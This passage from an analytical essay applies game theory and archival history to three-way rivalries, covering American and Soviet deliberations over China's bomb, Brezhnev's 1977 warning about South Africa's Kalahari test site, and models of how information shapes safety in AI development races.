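which simplifies to *q* < 16/25, or 64 per cent. The threshold is high because A gains little by shooting even when the pact is real. Suppose A puts the chance of a pact at 30 per cent and then hears that B and C have met in secret. If such a meeting is three times as likely with a pact as without one, A's estimate rises to 56 per cent and it still holds fire. If the meeting is five times as likely, the estimate rises to 68 per cent and A fires at C.

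A also has reason to doubt that B would join such a pact. If A holds fire and both partners keep to the pact, B survives only 22 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent without a pact, while C survives 78 per cent of the time. B would be helping to kill A, whom C might otherwise leave until later. C could promise to spare B afterwards, but nobody could enforce the promise. C would also be tempted to break the pact earlier if B shot at A and missed, because C would have a 2/3 chance of surviving by killing B and only a 1/3 chance by killing A as agreed.

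The pact makes sense if B and C don't mind sharing the world with each other. So A needs to know what they want, as well as whether they have met.

States rarely need to be the last survivor, and if each duellist wanted only to live, all three could keep missing forever. Unlike a dead duellist, a state with well-protected nuclear weapons can strike back after an attack. The duellists' skills are also fixed, so A loses nothing by waiting, while a state that waits may see a rival grow stronger. This last difference matters most for the Chinese case. The two best shots in the duel fire at each other, but in 1963 the strongest of three rivals sought help from the second strongest against the weakest, China, because they might still be able to stop it from getting the bomb.

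### Washington asks Moscow

In January 1955, Mao Zedong decided to build nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union helped at first, but cooperation began to break down in June 1959, and Moscow never delivered the sample bomb it had promised. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) covers the American side of what followed.

President Kennedy told his National Security Council in January 1963 that the main purpose of a test-ban treaty was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. His envoy Averell Harriman wrote to him that Washington and Moscow together could compel China to stop, if necessary by threatening to destroy its facilities. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised that an American attack without Soviet support could bring retaliation and escalation, but they thought China might quickly give in if the Soviets cooperated.

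In May, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security assistant, proposed a private exchange on the problem to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin wanted to talk about Germany. Washington was planning a NATO missile force that would give West Germany a part in decisions on nuclear weapons, and Dobrynin said this made it harder for Moscow to deal with China's ambitions. The two governments were worried about different third parties. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up the missile force, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

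At a White House meeting on 21 June, William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, said that with Soviet cooperation "the Chinese could be handled even if it required an accidental drop" on their facilities. Official editors cut the remark when they published the record, but Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, printed it in full. In July Kennedy instructed Harriman, who was in Moscow for the test-ban talks, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy was considering bombing. Bundy later said the discussions were just talk, but Burr and Richelson show that officials also commissioned plans for air attacks and sabotage.

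Khrushchev was not interested. He told Harriman that having the bomb would make China more restrained, and he would not admit to being worried. Washington learned little from this about what he really thought, because he would probably have given the same answer whether he was worried or not. A Chinese delegation had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow, and Burr and Richelson argue that it was politically impossible for him to discuss action against a fellow socialist state.

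American officials also disagreed about whether they should want Soviet help. Some of the State Department's Soviet experts argued in late 1963 that a small Chinese arsenal might deter Moscow without threatening the United States. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, expected a nuclear China to remain cautious. He thought an attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground. He also warned that Washington might not know where all the facilities were.

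Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, made the opposite case in September 1964. According to a memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964-1968, Volume XXX, China*, he looked fifteen years ahead and compared China's prospects with the growth of Soviet power since 1949. He thought bombing two key installations would gain two to five years, that China might prefer to say nothing about a secret attack, and that Moscow would approve privately even if it had to protest in public. Others at the meeting thought he had assumed the best outcome of attacking and the worst of not attacking, and he cheerfully agreed.

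By then President Johnson's senior advisers had decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it alone and without provocation. They left open the possibility of joint action with Moscow, and Johnson approved. On 25 September Bundy raised the matter with Dobrynin again. Dobrynin gave no direct reply but implied that Moscow already took a Chinese nuclear capability for granted. He also gently mentioned that the Soviet Union still had a treaty with China. This was not the private approval that Rowen had expected, though an ambassador might have said the same whatever his government intended. Dobrynin's answer effectively ended the American debate about attacking.

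The United States also knew less about the Chinese programme than its planners assumed. Its analysts expected a plutonium bomb and thought the known site at Baotou contained the reactor for it, but there was no such reactor there. They regarded the uranium plant at Lanzhou as unfinished, although it had been producing weapons-grade uranium since January 1964. Taiwan's intelligence services had reported that Lanzhou was active in 1963, but nobody in Washington seems to have believed them. Taiwan's warnings deserved suspicion because it wanted an attack on China, but this one was closer to the truth than the American estimate.

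On 15 October 1964 the CIA's scientific intelligence office wrote that China could test a bomb at any time and would probably do so within six to eight months. China exploded one the next day. When American scientists examined the fallout, they were surprised to find that the bomb used uranium.

### Moscow asks Washington

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops fired on a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Burr puts the Soviet dead at about fifty. More fighting followed, and that summer Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told a Pakistani visitor that he feared a Soviet pre-emptive attack. The visitor passed this on to Henry Kissinger, by then President Nixon's national security assistant.

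On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. A Soviet leadership planning a strike would have wanted to know, but one that only hoped to frighten China into negotiating over the border might also have asked, expecting word of the question to spread. The question was therefore strong evidence of a planned attack only if a bluffing leadership would have been unlikely to ask it. The State Department called it a curiosity and judged an attack less likely than not. Kissinger disagreed, writing in the margin of a memorandum that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly." The French foreign minister told Nixon that Moscow was trying to scare China into talks. Burr leaves open whether Davydov was testing reactions to a real plan,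 intimidating China, or both.

American officials also disagreed about what they wanted to happen. On 28 August William Hyland of Kissinger's staff wrote that a limited war between the Soviet Union and China would not be a disaster for the United States, and that it might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. This is the position of Simmel's third who rejoices. The next day the State Department's outside experts warned that a Soviet attack could strengthen Mao and destabilise both Asia and Europe. They also urged Washington to avoid appearing to collude with Moscow, because Beijing might believe the collusion was real.

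Two of Kissinger's aides worried that the Kremlin might take American silence as tacit acceptance of an attack on China, and Beijing could have taken it as a sign of collusion. But publicity would also help Moscow if it aimed to frighten China. When the director of the CIA spoke to the press on 27 August, as CNA describes, he both distanced the United States from the Soviet threat and publicised it. A few days later Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, addressed the fear of collusion in a public speech. On 29 September Kissinger warned Nixon that the Soviets were using the Americans to suggest that the two governments were consulting in secret. He asked for instructions telling American diplomats to deplore reports of a planned Soviet strike. Nixon initialled the request, but it is unclear whether the instructions went out.

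By then the danger was receding. The Soviet premier had met Zhou at Beijing airport that month, and within a few weeks the two sides agreed to negotiate. China dropped its demand that Moscow first recognise the old border agreements as "unequal treaties". CIA analysts concluded that Beijing had "flinched" under Soviet threats, which would mean the threats worked whether or not Moscow meant to attack.

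Beijing seems to have concluded that Washington was not part of a Soviet plan. Zhou told the French ambassador he had noticed that the United States had not tried to worsen the quarrel and would not gain from a war. This evidence is second-hand, and Zhou may have expected his words to reach Washington, but both governments soon made conciliatory gestures. In October the United States told China, through Pakistan, that it was withdrawing its destroyer patrol from the Taiwan Strait. China released two Americans whose yacht had strayed into its waters, and in December Pakistan's ambassador told Kissinger that the release was a direct response.

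The Soviet Union had asked whether the United States would stand aside. Soviet pressure on China gave China and the United States a reason to approach each other, and in the 1970s the United States even shared intelligence about Soviet forces with China. In Dittmer's terms, the triangle was becoming a "romantic" one with the United States in the middle.

### The alleged threat to Soviet cities

A more dramatic version appeared in 2010 in *Historical Reference*, a magazine from the publisher of the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. In the South China Morning Post's retelling, Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would launch nuclear missiles at 130 Soviet cities as soon as the Soviet Union fired its first missile at China. According to the news report *US threatened to retaliate if Soviet Union attacked China*, the magazine gave no source for its account or the words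 it attributed to Soviet leaders.

None of the American documents that Burr collects records such a threat. They show Kissinger, at the end of September, asking only for a statement deploring the reports of an attack. A spoken threat might have left no trace, particularly as Nixon and Kissinger often kept the State Department uninformed. But the magazine places the threat after China had begun dispersing its troops and aircraft, and by then, according to Burr, talks had already reduced the danger. The documents support the more modest claim that Washington opposed a Soviet attack and wanted Beijing to know it was not involved. They don't establish the opposite theory, which Burr calls controversial, that Nixon would have accepted an attack on China in return for Soviet help over Vietnam.

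The United States secretly put its nuclear forces on alert for two weeks in October 1969. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that the State Department's historians could not establish why, even with full access to the classified record. Nixon may have wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China, or he may have wanted to make Moscow press North Vietnam to negotiate. Even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not know the purpose, and he complained afterwards that this made it difficult to judge whether the alert had worked. On 27 October the CIA reported no sign of acute concern among the Soviets, and no mention of the alert in Soviet or Chinese news media or diplomacy.

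## Whether two rivals tell each other what they know about the third

In 1969 the Soviet Union sounded out Washington over China to learn what the Americans would do. In August 1977 it told them that South Africa was preparing to test a nuclear weapon. An acquirer that relies on secrecy has to allow for such warnings. Its programme can fail even if the one state able to stop it does not discover it, because another state may do so and pass on the information.

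### Two watchers

Suppose A is building the capability in secret and only B can stop it, perhaps because C has no forces within reach and no trade to cut off. B has a 30 per cent chance of detecting the programme, and C has a 40 per cent chance. If C keeps its findings to itself, B stops A 30 per cent of the time. If C always shares them, A escapes only when both B and C miss the programme. The probability of that is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, so B stops A 58 per cent of the time.

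A does not know whether C will talk. If *s* is the probability that it will,

P(B stops A) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 × *s*

If A would gain as much from success as it would lose from failure, it goes ahead as long as this figure is below one half, which means *s* must be below about 71 per cent. A may therefore go ahead even when it thinks C will probably talk. If A would gain twice as much as it would lose, it accepts any risk up to two thirds and goes ahead even if C is certain to talk. If A would gain only half as much as it would lose, a 12 per cent chance of sharing is enough to deter it.

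Sharing information does not make B and C more likely to stop A if each can stop A and would do so alone. A then fails whenever either of them detects it, which is 58 per cent of the time whether or not they share what they know. Each must be willing to act as well as able, because a state that could bomb A's laboratory may still prefer to tell the other rival and let it suffer the consequences of a war.

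The 58 per cent figure also assumes that B's chance of missing A is independent of C's. If both rely on satellites, a roof that hides the work from one will probably hide it from the other. Suppose C sees everything B sees and a little more. Sharing then raises B's chance of stopping A only from 30 to 40 per cent, and with equal stakes A goes ahead whatever C does.

Which rival A should hide from also depends on whether it expects C to talk to B. If C is sure to stay silent, A gains nothing by hiding from C, while halving B's chance of detection halves the risk, from 30 to 15 per cent. If C is sure to talk, A does better to hide from C, which is more likely than B to detect it. Halving C's chance of detection lowers the risk from 58 to 44 per cent, while halving B's lowers it only to 49.

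### Adding up weak evidence

Often each watcher has only a hint that a programme exists. Suppose B puts the chance of a programme at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, and then picks up a signal that is five times as likely if the programme exists as if it does not. By Bayes' rule the odds become 5 to 9, a probability of 36 per cent. If C has an independent signal of the same strength and passes it on, the odds become 25 to 9, or 74 per cent. In an earlier example, B had no idea how C would react and attacked only if it put the probability of a programme above 48 per cent, so it would attack after receiving C's signal but not on its own signal alone.

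Now suppose both signals come from the same defector, who talked to both governments. C's report adds nothing, so the true figure is still 36 per cent. If B counts the defector twice, it attacks on evidence that does not justify an attack.

If C will not name its source, its report loses most of its value to B, because B may not know whether the report is independent. Suppose a signal turns up half the time if there is a programme and one time in ten if there is none, and B thinks C's report is as likely to be a copy of the signal B already has as to be independent. The report should then raise B's belief only from 36 per cent to about 43 per cent, compared with 74 per cent if B knew it was independent. The rise is small because the agreement between the two signals makes a copy more likely. A copy always agrees with the original, while an independent signal might easily not have appeared.

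C may also be lying. Suppose B has no signal of its own and thinks there is an even chance that C wants A and B to go to war and would send a warning whether or not it was true. If an honest C would receive and report a signal at the rates just given, the warning raises B's belief only from 10 per cent to 13 per cent.

Such a warning can still be useful if it tells B where to look. Suppose B photographs the place, and a picture of suspicious structures is twenty times as likely if A has a programme there as if it does not. If the picture shows them, B's belief in the programme rises from 13 to 75 per cent, mostly because of its own photograph. Suppose also that a photograph would reveal a real site four times in five. If B finds nothing, its belief drops to 3 per cent, lower than before the warning. So a liar that names a place is likely to get caught, unless it picks one that merely looks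 suspicious.

### Reasons to tell and reasons to keep quiet

Suppose C has found A's programme, C would lose 30 if A succeeded, and B has a 30 per cent chance of finding the programme unaided. If C tells B and B believes it, B is certain to stop A. Telling B therefore raises the chance that A is stopped from 30 to 100 per cent. That increase is worth 21 to C, so C should tell B unless protecting its source is worth more. If B had a 90 per cent chance of finding the programme unaided, telling B would be worth only 3. A government with good intelligence of its own may therefore hear less from others.

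Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) that governments often want to reveal another state's violations but hold back for fear of losing the sources that an accusation would expose. An international organisation can help if it can act on the intelligence while keeping it secret. They collected data on intelligence that governments gave to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Once the agency became better at protecting secrets, governments shared more with it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The end of the Cold War may account for part of that change. Carnegie and Carson also point out that the arrangement gives influence to the state with the intelligence, because it can choose what to disclose.

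*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) argues that exposing a violation can also encourage others to commit one. This is a serious drawback among three rivals, because if B proves to C that A is acquiring the capability, C may decide it needs the capability too.

C may also stay silent because B is a rival too. If A's success would mainly hurt B, C may prefer to let it happen.

Rivals can sometimes gain by exchanging information about themselves. In *Information Alliances in Contests with Budget Limits* (2012), the economist Kai Konrad models a contest in which each player knows its own budget but not the others'. He finds that players who share this information only with each other benefit. One possible reason is that a poor player who learns its partner is rich can stop wasting money on a contest it would lose. Outside the model, each partner would be tempted to overstate its budget to scare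 the other off. A report about the third rival is less open to this problem, because the partner who receives it may be able to check it without the sender's help.

One rival may share secrets with another to draw it away from the third. Henry Kissinger did this with China. In December 1971, during the war between India and Pakistan, he met the Chinese ambassador to the UN, Huang Hua, and offered to give Beijing whatever the United States knew about the position of Soviet forces. In February 1972, while Nixon was in Beijing, Kissinger briefed Marshal Ye Jianying on the Soviet forces facing China. In November 1973 he offered early warning of a Soviet missile attack, but Beijing did not accept.

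Chinese commanders presumably already knew a good deal about the troops on their own border, and they had reason to discount figures from a government that wanted them to worry about Moscow. But the briefings were also evidence about American intentions. In 1969 Beijing had suspected the United States of colluding with the Soviet Union, and a colluding government would have been much less likely to share secrets whose exposure would anger Moscow, especially during arms control talks. It is hard to say how much this changed Chinese policy, since China was already moving towards Washington for its own reasons.

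### Brezhnev's letters

In 1977 South Africa's white minority government was increasingly isolated. It had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It had a pilot uranium enrichment plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, which it did not open to international inspection. The United States and France were its most important nuclear suppliers, so they had some influence over it. The Soviet Union had no diplomatic relations with Pretoria and was in much the same position as C in the first example.

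On 6 August 1977, President Carter received a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warning that South Africa was completing work on a nuclear weapon and had built an underground test site in the Kalahari Desert (Richelson, *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*, 2006). Brezhnev asked the United States and other governments for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear state from emerging (National Security Archive, *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977*, 2023). Moscow also approached Britain, France and West Germany. In his letter of 8 August to the British prime minister, James Callaghan, Brezhnev cited only "available information" (The Telegraph, *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*).

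Moscow's warning still revealed something about its sources, which is the kind of exposure that Carnegie and Carson describe. An American intelligence official inferred that the Soviet Union had improved its satellite photography with new cameras from the Zeiss works in Jena, according to a New York Times report that a New Zealand newspaper carried as NZPA's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*. Moscow evidently thought the warning was worth the exposure.

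On 8 August the Soviet news agency, Tass, also publicly accused the United States, Israel and NATO countries of helping South Africa towards the bomb. *Pages 28-31 from FCO 452131* (2023), a summary of a British file, indicates that British officials noticed the accusation came shortly before a conference against apartheid, due to open in Lagos on 22 August. Private letters would have been enough if Moscow had wanted only to stop a test, but a public charge could also embarrass the Western governments in front of African states that the Soviet Union wanted as friends.

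Both motives were probably real. The publicity also helped get a response, because four governments now knew that the others had heard the same charge, and none could quietly ignore it. White House officials later told the New York Times that they were impressed by Brezhnev's private approach, since he could simply have denounced South Africa in public, but Moscow had done both.

### The Americans look for themselves

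Washington was doubtful at first. Christopher (1977), the acting secretary of state, told Carter on 8 August that the United States had no evidence of a test site in the Kalahari or anywhere else in South Africa. But he did not dismiss the danger. The Valindaba plant could make enough highly enriched uranium for a small weapons programme, and a December 1976 report described experiments next to the plant that might have been connected with weapons.

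The Telegraph's report suggests that the Americans already had satellite pictures like the Soviet ones and had not told Britain. That is hard to reconcile with Christopher's secret memorandum, in which he had no obvious reason to mislead his own president. Perhaps the pictures existed but nobody had examined them closely, because analysts did not know which part of the desert to study.

Two days later Christopher sent the White House a draft of Carter's answer to Brezhnev, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (1977). It repeated that the United States had no evidence and asked for the site's coordinates, size, layout and anything else that would help Washington reach an independent judgement. Moscow would have struggled to supply these details if it had invented the site, and supplying real ones would have shown how much its satellites could make out. The draft also complained that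 Moscow had gone to the press, whereas Washington had raised sensitive cases with the Soviet Union privately.

This version of the letter may not have gone out, and Moscow may not have sent the coordinates. But by 13 August the American assessment had changed. Farley (1977), in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, told Christopher that South Africa had probably built an underground test facility, though the evidence was not conclusive and did not show whether a test was imminent. On 15 August Carter told Brezhnev that American reconnaissance had confirmed the Soviet reports. Officials told the New York Times that the photographs showed a testing tower and other structures needed for a nuclear explosion.

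Moscow and Washington had each photographed the site, so they had independent evidence that the structures existed. Their evidence about what the structures were for was less independent, because both governments were judging by appearances, and anything that made the site look more advanced than it was would have misled both. Something like this seems to have happened. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *South African Nuclear Program* (2018), South Africa had only a rudimentary device in 1977 and no highly enriched uranium for its core. Historians therefore believe that the planned test was a dry run without a nuclear explosion. The Soviet claim that a weapon was almost complete was an exaggeration or a mistake, and American intelligence assumed that South Africa could carry out a nuclear test within weeks.

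### Pressure on Pretoria

Farley, a State Department official, wanted to move before the Lagos conference. He feared the matter might otherwise go to the UN Security Council, and that South Africa, given time, might disguise or alter the site. He proposed asking France to join the United States in demanding an inspection, perhaps with Canada, Britain or the IAEA to make the findings more credible. If South Africa refused, the United States would end all nuclear cooperation with it. Farley would also have accepted South Africa dismantling the site without admitting its purpose.

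The secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, put the proposal to the French foreign minister the next day. In the cable, the State Department's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), he compared South Africa's talk of "peaceful purposes" with India's position when it tested a nuclear device in 1974. Washington meanwhile asked the Soviet Union to do nothing for a week that might interfere. The two superpowers had shared information, but after the exchange of letters Moscow had no part in the diplomacy. A White House official said this was because the Soviet Union had no relations with Pretoria.

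The Western allies acted together, but mostly on American evidence. The British were reluctant to cite evidence of a weapons programme and wanted to add the words "if true". On 20 August Vance (1977), in *South African Nuclear Test Issue*, instructed the embassy in London to confirm that Britain had received the American interpretation of the raw data, which he considered evidence in Britain's possession. The French had already told South Africa that their evidence came from the United States. Pretoria was therefore hearing from three governments that relied mostly on the same American evidence, so it would have been wrong to treat their agreement as confirmation.

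The United States limited what it told even its allies. Vance wanted the British to have only a general account of the French position and advised them to speak to the French and West German governments themselves. According to the State Department (1977) cable, a draft American statement on South Africa deliberately left out intelligence about the country's nuclear capabilities.

The demand for an inspection would have tested South Africa's intentions. Farley thought Pretoria was highly unlikely to allow one if the site was for nuclear tests, so its consent would have been strong evidence that it was not. But time was short, and on 19 August Vance and Christopher (1977), in *Possible South African Weapons Program*, told the embassy in Pretoria that the United States would accept South Africa's assurances for the moment. They asked South Africa to affirm that it neither had nor intended to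 develop nuclear explosives, that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and that it would not test any.

These assurances were easy for South Africa to give, and a government with a secret programme would have given the same ones as a government without one. On 22 August Christopher passed two of them on to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who called them a first step in the right direction. In Christopher's record, *Dobrynin Informed About South African Assurances*, his statement did not include an assurance about the Kalahari site itself. This may have been a matter of timing, since the Americans had received only partial assurances at first. A South African message at the end of August, which the Wilson Center's *Cable from South African Embassy in the US* (1977) summarises, did deny that the site was for testing explosives.

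Owen Horwood, a South African minister, soon made the denials harder to believe by declaring that if the country ever wished to do other things with its nuclear potential, "we will jolly well do so". The government had to issue an explanation, as The Press (1977) reported.

While Moscow was warning Washington about South Africa, Pretoria was trying to win American cooperation against a common enemy. Brigadier Van der Westhuizen, the director of South African military intelligence, suggested that Washington give South Africa full information about the forces in Angola, where Cuban troops had arrived with Soviet support. He argued that South Africa could then judge the threat to neighbouring Namibia, which it controlled, and perhaps reduce its own forces there. The State Department thought the South Africans knew the proposal would fail and were using it to stress their fear of the Soviet Union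 and Cuba.

### A cancelled test and a continuing programme

American analysts did not expect the pressure to end the programme. On 22 August Brzezinski (1977), in *Information Items*, sent Carter an assessment by officials from several intelligence agencies. They thought South Africa might briefly delay a test, but could foresee no circumstances that would make it give up the weapon. Brzezinski's *Information Items* of 25 August 1977 reported the State Department's view that South Africa would probably cancel or postpone the explosion and carry on with the weapons programme.

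The department even saw an advantage for Pretoria in being caught. The publicity about the site might impress South Africa's enemies nearly as much as a test, and the government could stockpile weapons in secret while still denying that it had a bomb. That would be a form of the doubt that Baliga and Sjöström analyse. Mallaby (1977) reports in *South African Nuclear Intentions* that in September an American official, Joseph Nye, told British diplomats that South Africa probably wanted to be on the brink of a nuclear capability to soften Western pressure over race and other issues.

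By March 1978 Moscow had sent a second warning, claiming that South Africa was equipping one test site, building another and constructing a reactor to make plutonium for weapons. This time the Americans could not confirm it. The State Department's *Non-Paper to Dobrynin on South African Nuclear Test Site*, which Vance gave to Dobrynin in reply, said that the Americans had no information about a second site or such a reactor. It added that activity at the Kalahari site was continuing, but American experts had not concluded that it was preparation for an explosion. It asked for any further evidence and for consultation before Moscow took the matter further.

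Moscow also learned from the reply something about what American intelligence could and could not detect. The reactor claim looks doubtful in retrospect, since the bombs South Africa later built used enriched uranium. If it was false, Moscow may have been mistaken, or it may have wanted to keep the pressure on Pretoria and the West. The success of Moscow's August 1977 warning made Washington willing to consider its next report, but not to accept it without evidence.

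Some eight months after the discovery, American intelligence officials were still "far from certain" what South Africa itself was doing, according to the Director of Central Intelligence's *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures*. They thought South Africa had probably changed the site after its exposure, as Farley had feared. The drilled holes were still deep and wide enough for a small nuclear explosion. The officials also expected South Africa to keep developing weapons, in secret if necessary and perhaps without testing them.

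They were right about this. After the government cancelled the test, the state arms company, Armscor, took over the programme. The enrichment plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in 1978, and South Africa had an operational bomb by the early 1980s. The bomb had a simple design that fired one piece of uranium into another and did not need a full test, so losing the test site was a smaller setback than it would have been with a more complicated weapon. South Africa eventually built six bombs and had started on a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk's government ended the programme. De Klerk revealed the programme in 1993, after South Africa had dismantled the weapons.

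### How well the secret held

Nicholas Emery-Xu and his co-authors, who study international technology races, cite South Africa as an example of successful secrecy, but that description does not fit August 1977. Both superpowers had identified the test site before South Africa had a usable bomb, and American officials had been suspicious of the enrichment plant for longer. In the two-watcher example, C's discovery reached B, and B acted on it.

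It fits the next decade much better. Richelson's documents show that in the 1980s the United States did not know how far South Africa's bomb program had got, although it already suspected the country and was watching it. South Africa could not hide that it wanted the option of a bomb, but it did hide how many bombs it had and when they were ready, which an attacker would have needed to know to judge whether it could still strike in time. The exposure may even have helped South Africa hide its progress, by showing it that satellites could see the Kalahari site. Iraq drew a similar lesson from the bombing of Osirak four years later.

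The first example in this section treats A as either stopped or successful, but South Africa was neither. The information Moscow and Washington shared prevented a test, at least for the time being, but did not stop South Africa from building the weapon. To do that, someone would have had to keep up the pressure for years or destroy the enrichment plant. In 1977 the United States threatened to end nuclear cooperation, but the intelligence officials had already advised that no credible threat from the West would be enough once South Africa had decided to test.

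South Africa planned to deny its nuclear weapons programme at first. If the country came under threat, it would acknowledge the weapons covertly, perhaps to the United States, and it would stage an open demonstration only if that failed. The covert acknowledgement was presumably meant to make the United States intervene on South Africa's side. South Africa never went beyond denial.

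## How knowing a rival's progress affects speed and safety

A state that hides its progress, as South Africa did, is harder to stop. But what rivals know about each other also affects how fast they work and how many precautions they skip, even when none of them can stop another. If the technology is dangerous enough, one state's accident harms all of them.

### Giving up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill at building AI, called its capability, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance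 of causing a disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 minus its enmity, so at an enmity of 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know:

- If nobody knows any team's skill, even their own, every team chooses *μ* ÷ (enmity × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1.
- If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses that skill ÷ [1 + enmity × (number of teams − 1)], again up to 1. Weak teams therefore take the most risk.
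- If everyone's skill is public, the leader wins and chooses its lead over the second team ÷ enmity, up to 1.

For an enmity of 0.9, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 1.44 | Three teams, *μ* = 1.44 | Two teams, *μ* = 6 | Three teams, *μ* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 20% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 49% | 61% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
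| Everyone's | 49% | 61% | 14% | 20% |

When *μ* is 1.44, a team can make up for most of a difference in skill by cutting safety, and a third team makes the race more dangerous whatever the teams know. When *μ* is 6, skill mostly decides the race. A third team still raises the risk if skill is public, because the leader is more likely to have someone close behind. But if each team knows only its own skill, a third team lowers the risk slightly, because only weak teams then cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against two others than against one. At this enmity, a third team lowers the risk in this way only when *μ* is above about 4.6.

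Armstrong and colleagues conclude that danger rises the more teams know about each other and themselves, with some exceptions. For example, at an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 1.44, two teams run a 36 per cent risk if each knows only its own skill, but 31 per cent if each also knows the other's. Lower enmity makes the race safer in all three information conditions.

### How much a small lead is worth

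In that model the team with the highest score is certain to win, although real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If *k₁* and *k₂* are the states' performance levels, again skill minus safety, then

P(state 1 wins) = exp(*mk₁*) ÷ [exp(*mk₁*) + exp(*mk₂*)]

where *m* is decisiveness. At zero the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows the better performer becomes certain to win.

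Suppose two states know they are equally skilled, both choose full safety, and enmity is 0.9. Each expects a payoff of 0.55, the average of 1 for winning and 0.1 for losing. If decisiveness is 1 and one state cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises only from 50 to 52.5 per cent. Its expected payoff falls to 0.52, so it keeps full safety. If decisiveness is 6, the same cut raises its chance to 65 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.62, so it makes the cut, and its rival has the same reason to do so. In the model's solution, two equal states each choose a safety level of 2 ÷ (decisiveness × enmity), up to 1. With enmity at 0.9, they take no risk until decisiveness passes about 2.2. Their safety is 0.74 when decisiveness is 3, 0.37 when it is 6 and 0.11 when it is 20.

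Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three conditions, which they call no information, private information and public information. They prove that a race with no information, where neither state knows even its own skill, is always at least as safe as one with private information, where each state knows only its own. With public information, states that discover they are far apart in skill compete less, but states that discover they are close cut corners to win. In the case they plot, with *μ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private information is riskier than public information when decisiveness is below about 6, and public information is riskier above that.

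The order changes because states that know they are close respond strongly to decisiveness. As it falls from 20 to 3, the two equal states above go from taking almost no precautions to taking most of them. If each state knows only its own skill, the two usually differ by more, so a moderate fall in decisiveness hardly changes who wins, and a state that knows it is weak keeps taking risks. Even in a very decisive race, public information need not be much more dangerous. In the limit where luck disappears, which Armstrong and colleagues' formulas describe, the two risks in the plotted case are practically the same, at 49 per cent. The extra danger from public information in this case is therefore greatest somewhere between a decisiveness of 6 and that limit.

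The limit also shows why a close second is so dangerous. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead in skill, enmity is 0.9, and the leader chooses a safety level of *s*. The laggard can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.3. Winning that way is worth *s* − 0.3 to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth 0.1 × *s*. These are equal when *s* is 0.33. Above that level the laggard does better by overtaking, so 0.33 is the most safety the leader can choose and still win. The laggard's own level is then 0.03. The leader wins, but its chance of causing a disaster is about two in three. With a lead of 0.9, the leader can choose full safety, because the laggard could overtake it only by cutting its own safety to 0.1 and would gain nothing by doing so.

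The analysis so far has counted only the winner's precautions, but a state that goes on to lose may also run dangerous tests. If both states' precautions count equally, each state's caution slows only its own programme, while its rival shares the benefit. With no information, no luck, and the same *μ* and enmity as before, the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 56 per cent.

A laggard can also be more dangerous before it catches up than after. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes risks while it is behind, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, a close race is riskier. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people seem to behave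 like the hostile laggard. But a setback in that game ruins only the player who took the risk, so the experiment covers the temptation to cut corners and not the fear of a shared disaster.

States may also disagree about how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave this for later work, but they expect that a state might cut corners because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive, even if it does not think so itself. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

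### Watching for a rival to speed up

Armstrong's teams and Emery-Xu's states choose their level of safety once. If rivals can watch each other over time, each can also choose to go slowly for as long as the other does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Both firms race if the danger is low, but they can keep pace with safety research if it is high enough.

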